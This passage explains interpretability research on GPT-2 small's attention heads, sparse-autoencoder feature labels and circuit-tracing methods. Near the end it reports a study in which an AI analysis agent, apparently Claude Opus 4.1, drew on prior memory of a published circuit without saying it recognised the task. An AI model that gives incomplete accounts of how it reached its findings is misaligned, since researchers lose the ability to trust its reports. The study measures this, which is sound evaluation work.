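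strength before thresholding = w₀·z₀ + w₁·z₁ + … + w₁₁·z₁₁

If head 9.6 contributes 2.0 to this sum, head 9.9 contributes 0.5, and all the others together contribute −0.5, the total is 2.0, and zeroing 9.6 brings it to 0. This prediction is exact because heads in the same layer do not affect one another.

### A feature labelled "causal relationships"

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, labels feature 9853 in layer 9 "causal relationships or reasons within a text". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the label, and the other data on the feature's page do not support it.

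The feature raises the scores of "Cobb", "Crom" and "Cunningham" most, followed by words such as "Crow", "Crown" and "Moss". The heads with the largest shares are 9.6 (0.27), 9.9 (0.19) and 9.0 (0.11), where an equal split would give each head 0.08. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers, and 9.0 is a backup name mover. The feature therefore looks much more like part of the mechanism for copying names, perhaps "Cobb" in particular.

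The feature is also active on only 0.001% of tokens, or one in 100,000, and the word "because" alone is much more common in English. Even if every activation occurred in a sentence that gives a reason, the feature would be inactive in almost all such sentences. The page lists no example texts, so a reader cannot check what GPT-4o-mini based its label on.

A proper test would measure how often texts fit the label without activating the feature, and how often texts activate the feature without fitting the label. To separate the two explanations for this feature, one could write sentences with and without a reason, each with and without an earlier mention of "Cobb". If the feature responds to "Cobb" whether or not the sentence gives a reason, the label is wrong.

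EleutherAI, a research group that has tested machine-written labels, warns that passing a test on randomly chosen counterexamples is weak evidence that a label is precise. Random text rarely gives reasons or mentions Cobb, so both labels would pass. EleutherAI instead takes counterexamples from texts that activate similar features, because a label must be quite precise to tell those apart.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a label that passed stricter checks, in a small two-layer model. One feature responds when a word that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again, such as "black" after "blackboard". Strong activations nearly always matched this description. A million tokens contained 68 cases that fitted the pattern but did not activate the feature, and manual inspection showed that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of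 them.

### Looking at every head through its features

The same study used the shares to find the ten features most closely linked to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and one of its authors inspected them all. Only 14 heads had ten related features. Another 8 had one or two unrelated features, 4 had features of exactly two kinds, and the other 118, or 82%, had a wider mix. This suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

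The figure depends on how broadly a role is defined. All ten features of head 5.10 raise the scores of words related to the topic of the text. The inspector counted the head as having several roles because the topics differ, but it could equally count as having one. Head 5.10 also had one of the two highest scores in Ryu's test for attention to plausible nouns, but a head that favours topic-related words might well score highly without detecting plausibility.

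Ten features are also a small sample, and the method is designed to favour features that come mainly from one head. Ten related features are therefore weak evidence that a head has only one role, although unrelated features are good evidence that it has several. The evidence for a single role is stronger for head 10.7, the negative name mover. McDougall and colleagues tested the label "copy suppression" across ordinary text and found that it explained 76.9% of the head's impact.

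Head 7.9 is the most relevant in the survey. Notes on the survey classify eight of the head's ten features as concerning reasoning or justification, with phrases such as "just because" and "we believe". But 7.9 is also one of the four S-inhibition heads in the circuit for names, and it is on Ryu's list of plausibility heads. The head therefore has three published descriptions, each from a different kind of prompt.

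Head 7.9 did not stand out when Lee and colleagues patched sentences containing "because" and "so". However, their word swaps did not change the connective, which means they could not have revealed a head that responds only to "because". Patching between "because" and "but" would be a fairer test of 7.9, although a positive result could still mean that the head responds to the wording rather than to the relation between the events.

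### Why a head attends to a particular word

Features of the attention output describe what heads write, but not why they attend where they do. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, address the second question by splitting up the attention score. Leaving out biases, the dot product of a query and a key depends on the matrices Q and K only through their product QᵀK. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, turns the score into 64 terms:

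qᵢ · kⱼ = Σₘ σₘ (uₘ · xᵢ)(vₘ · xⱼ)

Each term pairs a direction u at the attending position with a direction v at the attended position, with strength σ. A term is large and positive only if the vectors at those positions have substantial components along u and v respectively, and the two components have the same sign.

When a head in GPT-2 small gave one word over half its attention on the task about names, a few terms usually accounted for most of the score. To find them, Franco and Crovella set aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 4, 2, 0.5 and −0.7, they set aside the last two, which sum to −0.2, and keep 4 and 2. They typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often just 2 or 3. They could then look for the earlier heads that wrote in the directions corresponding to those terms, without constructing a second sentence for patching.

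*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined the method by removing contributions to a head's input until its attention to the chosen word falls below a threshold. This produces a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second.

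Head 9.9 moved the right name in both groups but received different signals. When the right name came second, several earlier heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same signal at the final "to", and the match drew 9.9's attention to the name. When the right name came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. An analysis based on sparse autoencoders partly supports this: the S-inhibition signal lowers attention to the name after "and" when the right name comes first, and raises it when the right name comes second. So "name mover" describes what 9.9 does in both orders, but "S-inhibition" describes what 8.6 does in only one.

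The descriptions of these signals call for some caution. Of 13,406 signals from GPT-2 small, 63% had a description that matched the signal's strongest contexts better than it matched random contexts. But random contexts are easy to reject, as EleutherAI's warning implies, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

For the packing sentence, one could split the attention score that head 10.0 gives "pack" into its terms, once with "because" as the connective and once with "but". If the same terms account for both scores and have the same size, the connective does not affect the score, though it could still affect the head's output.

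### Role information outside the heads

Some of the relevant information may not depend on any single head. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) froze GPT-2 small and trained a probe to answer questions about who does what in a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?", by marking words in the sentence. They then looked for MLP neurons whose activity distinguished agents (those who perform an action) from other roles, and set those neurons to zero.

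| Neurons removed | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neurons: change in score on agents | −9.4 | −0.8 |
| Random neurons, same score | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Time neurons: change in score on times | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| Random neurons, same score | 0.0 | +0.4 |

The scores are F1 points, averaged over five runs. In GPT-2 small, the probe clearly depends on the agent neurons, and this kind of perturbation is not harmful in itself. The effect is nearly absent in GPT-2 medium, so the finding does not carry over even to a larger model of the same family.

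The experiment supports a claim about what a trained probe can decode, not about what GPT-2 small predicts next. An agent also differs from a cause. John is the agent of the packing, but the cause is the trip to the airport. Griffiths and Musolesi's roles include causes, but they report no ablation for that role. Even so, a study that tests only the 144 heads could miss neurons like these. MLPs process each position separately, so the heads may supply the neurons with information about other words, but the combination that marks a word as the agent may first appear in an MLP.

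Zeroing whole layers supports the same conclusion. Griffiths and Musolesi needed about 11 of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers to account for 80% of the total effect on agents.

### Published labels as an answer key

If labels depend this much on prompts and methods, they are a poor standard for judging new analyses. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found this problem when they built an AI system to analyse the parts of six published circuits, including the one for names in GPT-2 small. The system used the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to design its own experiments and propose a role for each part. A second model judged whether each proposal matched the published label.

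Some disagreements arose because the labels were wrong. The system was right to question the published label "previous token head" for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. On 150 ordinary texts, that head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Agreement was also hard to interpret because Claude had prior knowledge of the circuit for names. When asked about it without any experiments, Claude listed the name movers and S-inhibition heads correctly, but wrongly included head 2.2, a previous token head, among the duplicate token heads. During the analysis, it did not mention that it recognised the task. To test whether it was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone does not explain its answers. Below that level, accuracy hardly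 changed, which could mean that Claude partly relied on memory or that it could still interpret the noisy results.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The test exchanges the matrices that determine where the heads attend, separately exchanges those that determine what the heads write, and averages the two changes in predictions. In the circuit for names, the heads most similar to 10.0 by this measure were the other name movers. The researchers then scored whole groupings, which score higher when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. The published groups for names scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. The published groups for the colour task in GPT-2 medium scored 0.02, so those labels separate the heads much less well.

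The measure may partly reflect depth, since heads in neighbouring layers receive similar input and the name movers are all in layers 9 and 10. It also applies only to the prompts in the test, so it can be used to compare heads separately on names and on "because" sentences. If head 10.0 is interchangeable with head 9.9 on names but not on "because" sentences, the two heads share one role and differ in another. The name mover label would then not explain what 10.0 does after "because".
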